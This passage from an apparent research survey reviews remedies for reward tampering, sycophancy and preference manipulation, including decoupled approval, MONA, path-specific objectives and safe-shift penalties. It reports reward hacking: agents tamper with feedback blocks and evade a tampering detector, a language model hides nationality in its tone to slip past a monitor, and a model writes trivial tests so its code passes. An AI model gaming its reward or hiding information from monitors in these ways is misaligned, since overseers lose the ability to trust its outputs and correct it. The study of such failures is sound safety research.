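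In their experiment, an agent moved around a three-dimensional world collecting apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10, lay behind a door the agent could unlock, and collecting it ended the episode. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. A network trained beforehand on the true rewards supplied the approval scores, with no added penalty for tampering.

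| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
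| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the fall in tampering came from rewarding approval one action at a time, which gives an agent no reason to seek out later chances to tamper. Agents trained this way still threw the blocks around when they came across them while gathering apples. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. When decoupling was combined with policy gradients, which adjust the probability of each action directly, the rate fell to that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. The averages come from only two runs per method.

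The tampering detector shows the risk of training against a critic. It was accurate at first, ending 98% of the episodes of an ordinary agent that had never trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to spin between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The experiment assumed an accurate overseer and used blocks in place of a person's opinions. Real overseers would find the task harder, because they would have to judge actions whose results they never see. Uesato and colleagues suggest that help from the trained agent, or a debate, might make this easier. Decoupling does not correct errors in overseers' judgement of the action they are asked about, so C would still score 9.

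### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Better oversight widens the range of plans that people can judge. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the policy within that range instead. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. If an opening compliment makes a user rate the end of a conversation 2 points higher, training credits the compliment with those 2 points. Under MONA, a step earns only

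immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of its future usefulness

The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what happens next, so the policy is rewarded for the compliment only as much as the overseer thinks it is worth. The policy can still learn long plans if the overseer understands the purpose of each step. An overseer who expects clickbait to lose the user's trust can also rate it lower, which answers the complaint that one-step training favors clickbait.

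The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote a program. It earned points for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task, and for passing them with its program. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. The starting point was artificial because Gemini could already solve most of the problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer and left training to improve it.

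In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances more favorably than those of an English teacher with identical figures. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

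The third setting was a small grid world where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box to score twice. The MONA agent pushed in a single box, as intended.

All three exploits need an early step that pays off later. MONA does nothing about exploits that need only a single step. The programming model could still have written code that recognized the test inputs and returned the expected outputs, and a chatbot could still tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and rewards, but they acknowledge that a policy can still gain by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. A policy is more likely to do this if it can explain its actions before the overseer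 scores them.

The protection also depends on how the overseer makes the estimate. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model make the decision and used the result as the approval score for the summary. The policy quickly learned to signal nationality to the frozen model. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward and might not mention that the developers never wanted the signal.

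This counts against hindsight feedback, another remedy for sycophancy, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025. Before rating an answer, overseers see a simulation of its consequences. A shopper who learns that a product lacks the promised feature will no longer reward the lie, so hindsight should help with plain falsehoods. But ratings that depend on outcomes also reward a policy for arranging outcomes that look good. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to have overseers judge in advance and to deal with one-step deception by other means.

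The drawback of MONA is that a policy can't learn good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo played in its winning match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought better monitoring would be enough.

### Ignoring one route to the reward

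MONA cuts off all credit for later rewards, including the loyalty that a recommender earns through good service. The 2022 paper by Farquhar and colleagues on path-specific objectives tries to be more selective. It marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning that nobody can easily define a good reward for it and that deliberate action can easily damage it. A user's political views are an example. The policy then gets credit for all the effects of its actions except those that run through the delicate part:

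score of action a = reward if the policy takes a, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

In a small demonstration, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short route as though the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. The objective therefore removes the agent's reason to cause the change but leaves it free to respond to the change.

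The researchers then returned to the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which users become more interested in whatever topics they see. They treated users' tastes as delicate and their loyalty to the service as something the recommender could legitimately influence. Averaged over 100 runs, the path-specific objective slowed but did not stop the drift in tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Much of the drift was a side effect of recommending news at all, since even random recommendations moved tastes a little, and accurate ones moved them faster by showing people the same topics repeatedly.

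They also tried an earlier idea from Krueger and colleagues, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step so that it seldom serves users it has already influenced. This resembles taking ratings only from people new to the policy. Users' tastes drifted less at first because the swapping slowed learning, but later drifted more because it had made the recommenders more accurate.

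To use a path-specific objective, developers must know how the user would have changed under the default action. Experiments can't in general reveal this over several steps, because nobody can observe the same person with and without the changed tastes. They therefore need a simulator or further assumptions. The researchers suggest three substitutes: predicting the user's tastes under a trusted policy, predicting how tastes usually drift, or holding them fixed at their starting point. On this view, scoring by a frozen model of someone's preferences is the third substitute.

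### Scoring by earlier or counterfactual preferences

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain the choice of standard. If an agent is told to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximize the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, it again can't influence its goal. It can still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

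They tested the counterfactual version in their grid world, where an agent asks a parent which career to pursue. They treated the mother's answer as correct, because the default behavior was to walk to her. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked the father, who stood closer, and expected to earn 5.2 points. Judged by the mother's answer, it earned only 2.45, because the parents often disagreed. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

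For a chatbot, the counterfactual question is what a person would have thought of an answer if they had never used the chatbot. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent can learn to predict this if people's reactions have stable causes that work the same way whether or not they have used it. The agent may then ignore a real correction because the person would not have made it in the counterfactual situation. It also still has a reason to find out what the person would have wanted, and could do so in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating them.

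Kasirzadeh and Evans object to remedies that assume users' interests don't affect their clicks. For recommenders, this objection applies to the counterfactual method. It also rules out two other designs that Everitt and Hutter analyze: agents that plan for changes in their own reward function, and agents that learn the intended reward directly from the user's data.

Scoring recommendations by a model of the user's preferences avoids this objection, but developers have to keep the model up to date. The model should change if a user becomes interested in politics independently but not if the recommender caused the interest, and the clicks may look identical in both cases. Path-specific objectives also allow interests to affect clicks, and they have the same problem when developers have to predict how tastes would have changed without the recommender.

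### Penalizing unusual changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues (2022) try to learn how users' tastes change, using records of what users saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's present tastes from their history, and a fixed rule converts that estimate into a prediction of what the user will choose from the next list. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the real choices, without ever giving it the tastes themselves.

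Under the rule, a user chooses an item with probability proportional to its frequency in the list times e^(β × fit), where fit measures how well the item matches the user's tastes and β measures how consistently the user picks the best match. If two items are equally common and have fits of 1 and 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better match 73% of the time and one with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time. This is why recommenders in the simulation gained by steering people toward tastes that made their choices predictable.

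To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it propose a list, then they simulate the user's choice, add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat. On simulated users, the network estimated tastes almost as well as a method given the true rules for how tastes change, and it stayed fairly accurate when the assumed rule for how users choose was somewhat wrong. It also correctly forecast how tastes would drift under random recommendations.

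The next step is to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good changes. They list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to go badly wrong, and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe shift is no change at all. The other is the change that would occur under random recommendations, which they call natural and use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They measure a departure by how much of the engagement with the chosen items would disappear if the user had the safe tastes instead. The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three numbers, with equal weight on each:

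engagement by present tastes + engagement by original tastes + engagement by natural tastes

An item that appeals only to people the recommender has changed does well on the first term and badly on the other two. The table compares recommenders that planned ahead, using the simulated users' true tastes:

| Recommender | Present tastes | Original tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the users, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
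| Trained on the users, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Trained on the learned model, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Trained on the learned model, with penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender trained on the learned model as when it trained on the users. This matters because a company could build such a model from existing records, without trying out manipulative recommenders on real people. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30% for the recommender trained on the users and 14% for the one trained on the model. The penalty was designed to improve the scores in the last two columns, so better scores there show that it achieved its aim, not that users were better off.

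The penalty also brings back the problem of exploiting a learned evaluator. The same model of users simulates the choices that the recommender trains on and estimates the tastes used to calculate the penalty. If the model wrongly predicts that certain items leave people's tastes alone, a recommender can use those items to change people's tastes without being penalized. The model's estimates were worst for the recommender that changed users most. For the recommender trained on the model without a penalty, the model overstated the sum of the three numbers by 3.8 points. Measured by natural tastes alone, its estimate was 1.48, while the true figure was −1.83. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly and slightly underrated the penalized one, so there is no sign that the penalized recommender had exploited it. But each recommender could choose from only six types of list, which left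 little room to search for errors, and a platform with millions of items would leave far more.

The standard itself has two other weaknesses. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, so it would discourage a music service from slowly introducing someone to jazz. And the earliest tastes on record may already reflect years of exposure to older recommenders. If people form their preferences through interaction, as *Constructive Alignment* argues, no record shows what a user preferred before any influence. Random recommendations wouldn't reveal this either, because they also affect people. Carroll and colleagues present their safe shifts as a cautious first attempt, and they expect real users to change in more complicated ways than simulated ones.

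### The remedies side by side

The table rates each remedy used alone. Several entries are based on simulations or on reasoning about incentives, because few researchers have tested the remedies on people.

| Remedy | Exploiting the evaluator | Misleading the overseer | Changing the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed evaluator | Helps | Does nothing about mistakes that raters share | Harms if the policy has influenced the raters |
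| Frozen evaluator | Harms by keeping errors in place | Does nothing | Helps if it scores single outputs |
| Ratings from people new to the policy | Helps | Does nothing | Helps while developers can find such people |
| KL limit | Helps by restricting the search | Slows it | Slows it |
| Several evaluators | Helps with errors they don't share | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| More information, critiques or debate | Does nothing directly | Helps until the policy finds what the helper misses | Does nothing about standards that have already shifted |
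| Filters and safety data | Helps with outputs the filter recognizes | Helps with blatant cases, but can favor subtler ones | Little evidence |
| Decoupled approval | Does nothing | Does nothing | Helps if the influence raises all ratings equally |
| MONA | Helps with exploits that take several steps | Does nothing about one-step deception | Helps if the change pays off only later |
| Path-specific objectives | Can harm through errors in the model of users | Does nothing | Helps, but side effects remain |
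| Earlier or counterfactual preferences | Can harm as the predicted preferences go out of date | Does nothing | Helps |
| Penalty for leaving safe shifts | Can harm by adding a learned model to exploit | Does nothing | Helps in simulation |
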